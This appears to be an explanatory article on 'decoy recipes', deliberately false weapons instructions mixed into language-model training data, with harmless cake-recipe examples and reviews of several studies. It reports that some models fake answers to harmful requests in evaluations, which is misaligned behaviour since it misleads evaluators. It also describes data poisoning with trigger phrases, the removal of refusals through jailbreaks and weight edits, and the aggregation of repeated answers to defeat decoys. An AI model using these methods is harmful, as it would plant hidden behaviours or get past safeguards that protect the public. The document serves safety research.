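# Mixing fake weapons recipes into AI training data to make dangerous knowledge unreliable

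## How language models acquire weapons knowledge and what a decoy recipe is

A decoy recipe is a realistic but deliberately wrong set of instructions for something dangerous, written so that a language model will learn it. Most safeguards against AI systems helping people build weapons try to keep the model from answering. Decoys are meant to make the instructions fail if it answers anyway. Researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, have run experiments on the idea since 2025.

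A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In training, the model predicts each next token of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them one by one. If thousands of web pages say to bake a cake at 350°F, "350" becomes a likely continuation of "preheat the oven to", and the model can answer questions about baking temperatures. A page that says 450°F makes "450" more probable by the same process.

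### How facts get into a model

Language models are trained in stages, the longest of which is pretraining on general text. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of removing dangerous biology from training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web pages. They then trained the models on 50 billion tokens of more selected text in a shorter stage called annealing. Half of that text was also web pages, and the rest was mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers.

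During annealing, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls towards zero, and the developer changes the data mixture. Developers commonly cut low-quality text and raise the share of text dense in knowledge, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *Jais 2* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model family, reports that average test scores improved on a small trial model when the developers raised the share of chosen subjects in the last 10% of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes dropping lower-tier web text from the annealing mixture altogether. Anyone who wants a model to learn something specific, true or false, has good reason to consider adding it at this stage.

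Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and they can also use it to teach the model claims. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The researcher first writes an account of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then comes up with kinds of document that might mention the claim, drafts many of each, and revises them for realism and consistency. The researcher fine-tunes the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining data. Most of the paper's experiments used 40,000 documents. How well SDF works depends on what *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls belief depth, meaning whether the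 model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it under challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge.

How often a fact is repeated in the training data strongly affects how well a model learns it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises its probability in the model, but that the model loses part of this gain as training continues. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the chance of correct recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so going from ten mentions to a hundred helps about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. The experiments in *LMEnt* (2025) suggest that when a fact first appears in training and how documents name its subject may also matter.

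### Why scattered science can add up

Much of the knowledge relevant to weapons is ordinary science. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, gives the standard example that the same facts about virology could help someone design a vaccine or a new pathogen. People in the field call such knowledge dual-use, and a web-scale corpus contains a lot of it.

Hazardous uplift is the added chance of success that a model gives someone trying to cause serious harm. If that person would succeed with probability p₀ unaided and p₁ with the model's help, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. A single textbook fact adds almost no uplift. The worry is that a model could pick out the relevant facts, put them in order and answer follow-up questions for someone who could not have done this alone. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could give people with basic scientific training significant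 help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (quoted in O'Brien and colleagues).

A model may also infer things that no document in its training data states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The paper reports that this ability is unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated structures, and inferring a laboratory protocol is a very different task from identifying a city. Still, the result means that deleting every explicit recipe from the training data does not guarantee that the model lacks the knowledge.

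Researchers cannot responsibly test models on real weapons instructions, so they use stand-ins. The usual one is WMDP-Bio, a public four-option multiple-choice test of biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. It measures stored facts and is weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out a procedure. A model can also beat random guessing without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both weaknesses matter when testing decoys, which are meant to make a procedure fail.

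### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A developer who does not want a model to give out dangerous instructions usually fine-tunes it on examples of refusal. This makes the model likely to refuse a dangerous request but does little to the parameters that store the underlying facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without removing them, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

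There are two well-known ways to get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It needs no access to the parameters, so it threatens any model the public can talk to. A fine-tuning attack is further training by an outsider to restore what the developer suppressed. It is a particular problem for open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run and alter, and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues report that in earlier work, attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. In their own experiments, even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text eroded one of the stronger protections.

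Refusal training therefore controls whether the model answers, but not what the answer contains if the refusal fails. Decoys are an attempt to control that content.

### A cake with five settings

Baking makes a safe example, and researchers already use it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on false cake-baking tips, among them an oven at 450°F and frozen butter where the true advice is 350°F and butter at room temperature. Three more settings complete a recipe:

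| Setting | True recipe | Decoy recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Oven heat | 350°F | 450°F |
| Butter | Room temperature | Frozen |
| Liquid | Milk at room temperature | Boiling water |
| Baking time | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Cooling | Ten minutes in the tin, then a rack | Straight into the freezer |

Suppose, as a simplification, that the cake fails if any one of the five settings is wrong. A model that gives the true value for each setting nine times in ten, independently, produces a fully correct recipe with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the chance per setting falls to one half, the chance of a fully correct recipe falls to about 3%. Long procedures therefore look like promising targets for false text, because a small chance of error in each setting compounds over the whole recipe.

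However, assuming that the model chooses each setting independently can overstate how well the decoy works. A model that has learned both recipes whole may recite one of them from start to finish. In that case, an even chance of getting each setting right gives an even chance of a good cake.

### What counts as a decoy

A decoy recipe is a deliberately false recipe made for a model to learn. It is realistic enough that a reader without expertise would not notice anything wrong, but its errors prevent a person who follows it from making the product. A cake recipe that misdates the invention of baking powder is not a decoy, because it still yields a cake. In terms of uplift, an effective decoy brings p₁ back down to p₀, or below it if the person would otherwise have found true instructions elsewhere.

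Realism matters here mainly because the decoy has to convince the person who gets it from the model. It seems to matter less for the model's learning. In the experiments of *Believe It or Not*, consistency between documents and direct reinforcement of the claim mattered more than how authentic the documents looked. O'Brien and colleagues produced two false versions of a body of biology papers, only one of which is realistic enough to count as a decoy. In that version, a language model changed advanced details in ways that a non-expert would probably miss. In the other, it added so much school-level cell biology that the papers were close to nonsense.

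A decoy recipe is wrong on purpose, unlike a misprint. If a cookbook prints 450°F by mistake, the error is realistic and ruins the cake, and a model might learn it just as it would learn a decoy. But because nobody intended the error, nobody has chosen how often it appears or made sure other sources agree with it, and the publisher will want to correct it.

A language model that has never read a cake recipe may make one up when asked. The invented recipe can look convincing but will probably fail. However, the model may guess a correct value by chance, and it may guess differently when asked again, which would reveal that it is guessing. A decoy is a recipe made wrong on purpose, and if the training has worked, the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

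Incompetent compliance is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to harmful requests so that they stayed plausible but were thoroughly wrong, then trained small models on the rewritten answers. Each rewritten set of instructions meets all three conditions, so it makes sense to call the training texts decoys. But the model may instead learn a habit of answering certain requests badly. It could still hold the true recipe, and might give it when the question comes in another form. SDF aims to change what the model treats as true in any setting.

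A deliberately useless recipe is not a decoy if it is marked as fiction, whether by appearing in a fantasy novel or under the heading "fictional, do not attempt", because a model that learns the recipe can also learn the label. Wang and colleagues recommend that a developer who applies SDF to a widely used model tell the model so, without necessarily listing the false claims. A recipe covered only by such a general notice is still a decoy, because nothing marks that particular text as false.

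### Dilution, replacement and filtering

Suppose a corpus contains 100 pages with the true cake recipe. Dilution keeps those pages and adds decoys. With 300 decoys, the true version makes up 100 of 400 recipe pages, or 25%. Reducing the share of T true pages to a fraction s takes T(1 − s)/s decoys, so reaching 1% here takes 9,900. The model's chance of repeating the true recipe may differ from this share. Replacement removes the 100 pages or rewrites them as decoys, so that only the false version remains. Filtering removes the pages without adding decoys, which should keep the model from learning the recipe.

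Filtering and replacement both require finding the true text among hundreds of millions of documents. To find it, O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for suspicious terms and, in one version, passed those with at least two such terms to a trained classifier. Any true text the search misses stays in the corpus. Dilution requires a large volume of fake text but no search, and the model still sees the true text.

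Experiments do not always fit a single category. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out the true text and then mixed false biology into the annealing stage, which amounts to replacement. Wang and colleagues describe overwriting a model's hazardous knowledge, but they introduced the false documents after pretraining had finished, so by the definitions here their method is a form of dilution in which all the decoys come last.

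### Where decoys could enter

| Point of entry | Who controls the text |
|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone can publish; developers choose what to collect |
| Pretraining corpus | The developer, often working from datasets compiled by others |
| Annealing mixture | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | The developer; for open-weight models, also anyone with a copy |

Posting decoys on the open web offers the least control. The person posting them cannot know whether a developer will collect them, and a quality filter may remove them. Posting many copies of a decoy might not help, because developers commonly remove duplicates, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their web pages, and could keep only one. Anyone browsing the web could also read the decoys, including people who never use a language model.

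A developer adding decoys to its own data avoids most of this. The training stage then determines what share of the data they make up. In a training run as large as O'Brien and colleagues', 100 million tokens of decoys would be 0.02% of the pretraining text and 0.2% of the annealing mixture. They could make up all of the fine-tuning data.

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can also add weapons knowledge through fine-tuning. Someone who has the true recipe can train the model on it after the developer's last chance to add decoys.

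## Who has proposed false recipes and how each scheme is meant to work

Language models already make mistakes about dangerous subjects without being trained to. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early analysis of how AI could help people make biological weapons, notes that made-up answers may frustrate or mislead a malicious user, but predicts that these errors will probably disappear as models improve. Proposals for false recipes aim to keep a model wrong about a few dangerous subjects while it gets better at everything else.

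### Disinformation meant to outlast a jailbreak

Christopher Rodriguez, in *How Can We Stop Large Language Models from Being Used for Biological Terrorism?*, proposed injecting disinformation about dangerous subjects into language models. He wrote it as a four-week project for BlueDot's Pandemics course of October 2023. He suggested putting mistakes into protocols for making viruses, which would be decoy recipes, and also spreading confusion about weaknesses in biodefence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

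1. Language models can help unskilled people with small budgets to make dangerous pathogens. (Empirical.)
2. People can get around refusal training, and they can get around filtering by giving the model the missing information, through fine-tuning or in a prompt. (Empirical.)
3. Disinformation becomes a stable part of the model, which returns it whenever the subject comes up, even after a jailbreak or added data. (Empirical.)
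4. People who receive wrong instructions are less likely to succeed. (Empirical.)
5. Some errors can lead plotters to use services in ways that attract the authorities' attention. (Empirical.)
6. The disinformation does little harm to ordinary users. (Empirical, and implied more than stated.)

Rodriguez concludes that developers should add disinformation to their existing safeguards. His argument also depends on the premise that it is morally acceptable for developers to deceive people about these subjects. His published summary reports no experiments, so the argument relies on evidence from other sources.

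The claim of persistence matters most, because persistence would make disinformation better than filtering. *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023) provides some support for it. Researchers adjusted a language model's parameters using a single false medical statement, and the model then gave false answers consistent with that statement in other contexts. For example, after they taught it that aspirin treats cancer, its answers on the subject mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often.

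It is harder to make a decoy survive correction. A decoy has no special protection against someone who later trains the model on the true recipe, or who puts that recipe in the prompt for the model to read.

Some indirect evidence suggests that wrong instructions make people fail. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a laboratory trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran with 153 people who had minimal experience in biology. Only four of the participants with AI help completed the core tasks, one fewer than in a control group that could only use the internet. Joe Torres, one of the study's authors, said that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers, which caused participants to fail. These errors were accidental, and the trial did not compare models with and without decoys. Detection depends on what plotters do with a wrong answer and on whether anyone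 is watching.

### Noise in chemical datasets

*Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) proposes corrupting part of a dataset before publishing it. The scheme is meant for property predictors, which take a description of a molecule and output a number, such as its toxicity. Unlike language models, these do not write instructions, but the paper is relevant here because it compares false data directly with missing data.

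Other researchers had already shown that someone could turn a drug-discovery model to proposing highly toxic molecules. Campbell and colleagues wanted to make this harder for individuals and small groups who train their own models. Their argument has five premises:

1. People with moderate expertise can train a predictor on public data, so safeguards in someone else's model will not stop them. (Empirical.)
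2. Leaving dangerous molecules out of the data does not stop a predictor from extrapolating to them. (Empirical.)
3. Adding noise to the dangerous part of the data makes predictions much worse there and not much worse elsewhere. (Empirical, and the premise that the paper tests.)
4. People who would misuse the data cannot get a clean copy. (Empirical. The authors accept that states may be able to rebuild the data.)
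5. Sharing the rest of the data is worth the remaining risk. (A value judgement.)

To illustrate the method, suppose a dataset lists cake recipes and the height of each cake, and the publisher wants to stop anyone from predicting which recipes make very tall cakes.

1. The publisher chooses a threshold, say 10 cm, and marks every taller cake as sensitive.
2. For the sensitive cakes only, the publisher changes the recorded height (label noise), the recipe (feature noise) or both.
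3. The publisher releases the altered dataset, and other people train models on it.
4. To see whether the method worked, the publisher compares the models' predictions with the true heights, separately for tall and short cakes.

Write x for the recipe, y for the true height, f̂(x) for the prediction, and s = 1 for a sensitive cake. The publisher wants the average squared error to be much larger in the sensitive region:

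E[(f̂(x) − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f̂(x) − y)² | s = 0]

This error has two parts, squared bias and variance. Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much predictions differ between models trained on different samples. Label noise that is right on average mostly adds variance, and a model can average much of it out if it has enough data. Feature noise also adds bias. If tall cakes appear beside the wrong recipes, the link between recipe and height looks weaker than it is, so the model's predictions vary too little from one recipe to another. More data with the same noise does not correct this.

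Campbell and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of model:

| Model | Data | Noise compared with omission |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve fitted by least squares | Artificial points from a cubic equation | Feature noise added bias and variance where intended. Omission also raised error there, but made the fit less stable everywhere |
| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | Artificial data with 50 inputs | Feature noise caused more error in the sensitive region than omission did |
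| Graph convolutional network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds | Measured lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for octanol over water | Omission generally did well. Feature noise produced a similar gap in error, while label noise often had little effect |

Only the graph network was trained on real molecules. To add feature noise to its training data, the researchers replaced a molecule with a related one and kept the original measurement. They controlled the amount of noise by choosing how similar the replacement had to be. They tried four thresholds for what counted as sensitive.

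They recommended feature noise, feature and label noise together, or omission, and concluded that label noise alone was not enough. The main advantage of noise over omission was that a publisher could choose how much error to add. That advantage is fairly modest, since deleting the sensitive molecules worked about as well on the real data. Lipophilicity is also a harmless stand-in for the properties that worried the authors.

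Random noise is also less consistent than a decoy recipe. The weak results for label noise suggest that this could matter, because inconsistent errors can cancel each other out.

### False textbooks with a general warning

In an online discussion in April 2025, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the SDF experiments of Wang and colleagues, described a hypothetical scheme for language models. He asked Jan Kulveit, a critic of SDF, to imagine that a developer had put realistic virology textbooks with false content into a model's pretraining data. The developer would tell the model that it had done this to weaken the model's knowledge of dangerous virology, and that it had not deliberately added any other misleading data.

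Marks compared the scheme to a university virology class. On the first day, the professor tells the students that the course will contain some false information, so that anyone who tries to use it for bioweapons research is more likely to fail or to trigger a monitoring system. He thought most people would not consider this a serious violation, and that the students would still trust the professor on other subjects.

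The argument behind the suggestion needs these premises:

1. False textbooks make a model less reliable about dangerous virology. (Empirical.)
2. The errors make misuse fail or bring it to someone's attention. (Empirical.)
3. A model that receives only a general warning cannot work out which claims are false. (Empirical.)
4. The warning preserves the model's trust in its developer on other subjects. (Empirical.)
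5. Misleading someone about a narrow, dangerous subject is acceptable after a general warning. (Moral.)

Marks said his team had tested whether a warning helps models identify the false claims. They told models about the technique and asked them what was really true, but the models still gave the implanted answers. Those models were much weaker than today's. Kulveit doubted that a warning would build trust and thought it might lead a model to distrust everything its developer teaches it.

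The classroom analogy is also incomplete. The professor warns the same people who might misuse the course, but in Marks's scheme the developer warns the model, not the user who might misuse its information. If the model passed the warning on, the user would learn that the model's virology was unreliable but not which parts to correct, so the scheme could still work. An honest virologist using the model would not know which parts to correct either.

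O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made their models harder to retrain on it. They reasoned that also teaching the models false biology might make this harder still, because an attacker would have to correct errors as well as fill gaps. When they tested the idea, they found no compelling evidence that adding false documents improved on filtering alone.

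### Decoys that appear only after an attack

The most detailed proposal so far is from 2026 and concerns open-weight models. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that removing the safeguards from such models was cheap and fairly trivial, as Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Mark Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, accepts that this will happen and tries to make the model give wrong answers afterwards. The argument is:

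1. People can remove an open-weight model's refusals by editing its weights. (Empirical.)
2. A model can learn to give false answers after this edit while behaving normally before it. (Empirical, and the main subject of the experiments.)
3. The attacker has no other source of correct information. (An assumption about the attacker, which may be false in a particular case.)
4. If acting on an answer is expensive, a source that is often wrong and does not mark its errors has little value. (Empirical, but the experiments do not test it on people.)

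To train such a model, the developer first removes the refusals from a private copy and collects its answers to dangerous requests. The copy then rewrites each answer to make one critical detail wrong, but keeps the rest and the confident tone. The developer trains the model intended for release on these decoys while simulating the removal of its refusals. Separate training objectives keep the model's refusals and harmless answers close to the original's when nothing has been removed. Finally, the developer samples answers from the model with the removal simulated and trains it to prefer flawed answers over usable ones, repeating this for up to eight rounds.

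Russinovich tested whether the simulation helped, using a harmless marker phrase. A model that learned the phrase under simulation produced it in about 0.5% of responses before the edit that removes refusals and almost 100% afterwards. With ordinary training, the figures were 78% before and 0.1% afterwards. In simpler schemes, removing a model's refusals might therefore also suppress false answers learned through ordinary training. But a fixed phrase is much simpler than a false protocol, so the result may not carry over.

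Of the eight models in the main experiment, seven met the targets for effectiveness and for preserving normal behaviour. After their refusals were removed, 51–90% of these models' answers to unseen dangerous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27–84 percentage points more than for the same models without decoys. Another language model judged whether the answers were flawed. In the part of a sample that a human expert could assess, the expert confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws this judge had identified, but also found many it had missed. Adjusting for the expert's verdicts roughly halves the estimated increase.

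In at least one case, decoys did not survive added data as well as Rodriguez had hoped. Russinovich fine-tuned one of the altered models on answers from an unrelated model without checking whether they were correct. The answers were largely true, and the share of fatally flawed answers from the altered model fell from 83% to 30%. Fine-tuning on deliberately false answers instead left the share at 87%.

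Repeating a request also weakened the protection. Russinovich combined details from 64 answers to the same request and got a fully usable procedure for 8% of requests with one model and 63% with another, although he tested only 24 requests on each. Combining answers works when the true detail recurs and the false ones vary, so the training decoys for a given answer all use the same false detail.

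By design, the scheme doesn't protect against ordinary jailbreaks, because the decoys stay inactive until someone edits the weights. It also fails if the original model is already public, because an attacker can use that model instead.

Some models give false answers to dangerous requests without any of this training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which more than 80 models could refuse a harmful request, comply with it or fake an answer. Many tended to fake an answer, and the researchers could not explain why only some did, even within one model family. Nobody had planned these errors or checked that they would make a procedure fail. They make decoys harder to test, because a jailbroken model may give a wrong answer without having learned a decoy.

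### Seeding the web, and what developers report

No one appears to have published a proposal to seed the open web with false weapons instructions, but propagandists already do something similar with political claims. According to Lawfare, state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. The same method could spread decoys without AI developers' cooperation, though they have good reasons to resist it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls on them to keep known foreign disinformation out of their models. Better defences against planted propaganda would probably also catch some decoys.

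No developer appears to have reported using decoys in a released model. Russinovich states that none of the models with decoys from his experiments has been released. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (September 2026) described biological safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that included blocking suspicious requests, vetting users for access to advanced capabilities and monitoring accounts. Some developers of biological models leave virology data out of training, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Neither article mentions decoys. A developer that wanted to keep its decoys secret might not report them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

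### How the schemes differ

| Scheme | Point of entry | Does the true information stay? | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Not specified | Not specified | Not discussed |
| Campbell and colleagues | Public chemical dataset | No, noise alters the sensitive entries | Method public, clean data private |
| Marks | Pretraining | Not specified | Model knows that some virology is false, but not which claims |
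| O'Brien and colleagues | Annealing | Mostly not, because they filtered it first | None, as a published experiment |
| Russinovich | Fine-tuning before release | Yes, the model keeps its knowledge | Public notice, but false details and original model private |

A developer can keep the decoys' existence secret, or disclose it and hide only which details are false. Russinovich draws on older work in computer security, where defenders plant fake files and passwords for intruders to find. The fakes have to be hard to tell from real ones, and they have to remain useful after attackers learn that defenders use them. Marks's textbooks and Russinovich's decoys could meet the second requirement, since knowing that some details are wrong does not reveal the right ones. Rodriguez's scheme, which is meant to lead plotters to the authorities, is more vulnerable to disclosure because a plotter who had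 heard of it could avoid any service the model recommended.

If the true information stays in the training data, the decoys have to influence the model's answers more than the true text does. If the developer filters it out, the decoys have less true text to outweigh, but filtering alone may provide most of the benefit.

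## How the amount and form of false text affect what a model learns

When true text stays in the training data, the effect of decoys depends on how many there are and on the pattern of their errors. A model learns something different from sixty pages that all give the same wrong oven temperature than from sixty that each give a different wrong one, even though the true temperature is equally rare in both cases.

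### Three ways to dilute a cake recipe

The difference is easy to calculate for the cake recipe with five settings. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a corpus contains 100 recipes for one cake, 40 true and 60 decoys, and a model simply reproduces frequencies, so that if 40% of the recipes list 350°F, it gives that temperature 40% of the time.

*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) suggests that a model trained on conflicting text may give several answers at random or settle on the most frequent one.

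**Scattered errors.** Every decoy gets all five settings wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over four false values for each setting. The true value of a setting then appears in 40% of the recipes, and each false value in 15%. If the model draws the five settings independently, it produces a fully correct recipe with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But the true value is still the most common one for every setting, so someone can get the true recipe by making the model always choose its most probable answer, or by asking many times and keeping the most common values.

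When the errors are coordinated, all 60 decoys give the same false version. The chance of drawing five true settings is still about 1%, but the false value of each setting now appears 60% of the time. Someone who asks the model repeatedly and keeps the most common value for each setting will therefore tend to get the false version.

**Light alterations.** Each decoy has only one wrong setting, and the errors are spread evenly across the five settings, so twelve decoys have the wrong oven heat, twelve have the wrong butter, and so on. Each setting is right in 88 of the 100 recipes, so the model produces a fully correct recipe with probability 0.88⁵, or about 53%. Only 40% of the recipes in the corpus are fully correct, but the model also learns four true settings from every decoy.

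| Decoys, 60% of all recipes | True value's share of each setting | Correct recipe if the model draws each setting independently | Correct recipe if the model copies one recipe whole | Recipe made of the commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings wrong, errors scattered | 40% | 1% | 40% | True |
| All settings wrong, errors coordinated | 40% | 1% | 40% | Decoy |
| One setting wrong, errors scattered | 88% | 53% | 40% | True |

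More generally, suppose decoys make up a share d of the recipes and each changes k of the n settings, with the changes spread evenly across the settings. The chance of a fully correct recipe is then (1 − dk/n)ⁿ. Changing three settings in each decoy would lower this chance to about 11%.

Lightly altered decoys can reveal a recipe that the developer has removed. If all 100 recipes were decoys, each with one of its five settings wrong and the errors spread evenly across the settings, each setting would still be right 80% of the time. The model would produce a correct recipe about a third of the time, and the most common values would together form the complete true recipe, although no page in the corpus contained it.

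A developer can avoid this by making the same change to the same setting in every decoy, much as Russinovich did with the critical detail in each answer. The most common value of that setting is then false. But the other four settings are correct in every decoy, so a user who finds the one error has a working recipe.

The number of decoys needed also depends on how many different false values they contain. If the decoys are split evenly among m false values, the true value stays the most common until its share falls below 1/(m + 1). Decoys split among four values must therefore outnumber true pages by more than four to one, while decoys that all repeat the same value need only a bare majority.

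Cutting the chance of a correct recipe to 1% takes about 150 decoys per 100 true pages if the model draws each setting independently, compared with 9,900 if it copies recipes whole.

Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If false events were spread randomly across articles, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%.

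Labeling an event "false" does not necessarily mean that the article is misleading. Still, false statements cluster, so one makes another more likely, and this can lead a model to track how reliable a document is. After writing 450°F, a model might assign a higher probability to frozen butter, and would then mix true and false settings less often than if it drew each one independently. A capable model might also weigh sources by their reliability instead of counting them, which would weaken the frequency assumption.

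### Scattered and coordinated errors in trained models

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

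He then divided the probability that a model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

A model of 86 million parameters trained with random errors assigned 59% of this probability to the correct solution. With a single false rule, the figure was 49%, just under half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the models wrote out answers, those trained with random errors also solved more test problems, 53% compared with 36% for those trained with the false rule.

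Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when the errors outnumbered them. With two random errors per correct solution, the model gave the correct one 45% of the probability, compared with the 33% expected from frequency alone. With four, it gave the correct one 36%, compared with an expected 20%. If decoys behave similarly, the frequency assumption somewhat overstates how well scattered errors work.

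Consistent errors did not have this disadvantage. When 60% of the solutions contained them, the same share as the decoys in the cake example, the model assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% contained them, it did so in 90% of pairs.

In another experiment, the wrong answer varied but depended on one visible digit of the problem, so a model could learn to predict it. In a model of 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share fell to 43%, compared with 55% when the errors were unpredictable. A similar gap appeared in models of up to 3 billion parameters. But the correct solution was still more probable than the particular false one chosen for the corpus, and Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or just become less confident in the correct one.

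If decoy cake recipes all contained the same predictable error, such as setting the oven 100°F too hot, a model could learn the error as a rule and apply it to cakes that appeared in no decoy. However, a user who noticed the rule could reverse it for every cake.

One result does not fit the pattern. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct, the false solution was somewhat less probable than the correct one, which kept 56% of the probability. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The result matters for decoys because a realistic one may also change a single detail and leave everything around it true.

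There are other reasons for caution. This is a preprint by a single author, who withdrew several claims from its first version. One of these claims relied on comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one. That comparison is misleading when errors are scattered, as in the cake example, where 40% beats 15% although most of the recipes are false. On the main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions by the stricter measure, although that measure is biased downwards at those sizes.

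Maths also differs from recipes because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic from one problem and use them to check another. A model cannot calculate most baking times that way, so true recipes may have less of an advantage over scattered errors. A test on ordinary text gives the finding about coordinated errors some support. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs with true ones in equal numbers. The models did no better than chance at rating the true paragraph as more probable.

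### How few documents can plant something new

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful text into a model's training data, may seem to suggest that very few decoys would be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiments on pretraining at the time, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to teach each one to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.

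Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. One hundred did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

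Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Some recipes may take more than 250 decoys to overwrite. The trigger phrase had no established meaning for the model to unlearn, and the clean text didn't show how to respond to it, so adding more clean text added almost no evidence against the new behaviour. A decoy recipe, by contrast, has to change the answer to a question that other pages in the corpus already answer correctly. If a larger corpus contains more true recipes, it also contains more evidence against the decoys.

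In the cake example, 250 coordinated decoys would make up 71% of the recipes if there were 100 true ones, but only 2.4% if there were 10,000. The constant-number result is therefore more encouraging for subjects with few true pages, either because they are obscure or because the developer has already filtered them. However, O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling benefit from decoys after filtering.

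Models process training text in batches and adjust their parameters after each one. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, it took more of them for the poisoning to work. The researchers suspected that the number of separate adjustments mattered, which would favour spreading decoys across many batches.

They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. This would favour adding decoys late, but they did not test whether the triggers survived the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, which matters here because reciting a false procedure with many steps is more complex than producing gibberish.

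### Medical misinformation against established facts

Medical poisoning experiments are closer to the decoy problem, because the false text contradicts many other documents. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues used a commercial language model to write 50,000 false medical articles for under $100. They mixed false articles into the Pile, a popular public training corpus, and trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. False text made up 0.5% or 1% of the smaller models' training data.

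The researchers then tried much smaller amounts. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, over 7% of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information.

The damage did not show up on common benchmarks, where the poisoned models did as well as before, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that covers the study. NYU Langone, where the research team is based, reports that a separate fact-checking system caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing answers with a database of medical relationships. A developer who added decoys could not rely on general benchmarks to find out whether the decoys had worked or had affected anything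 else.

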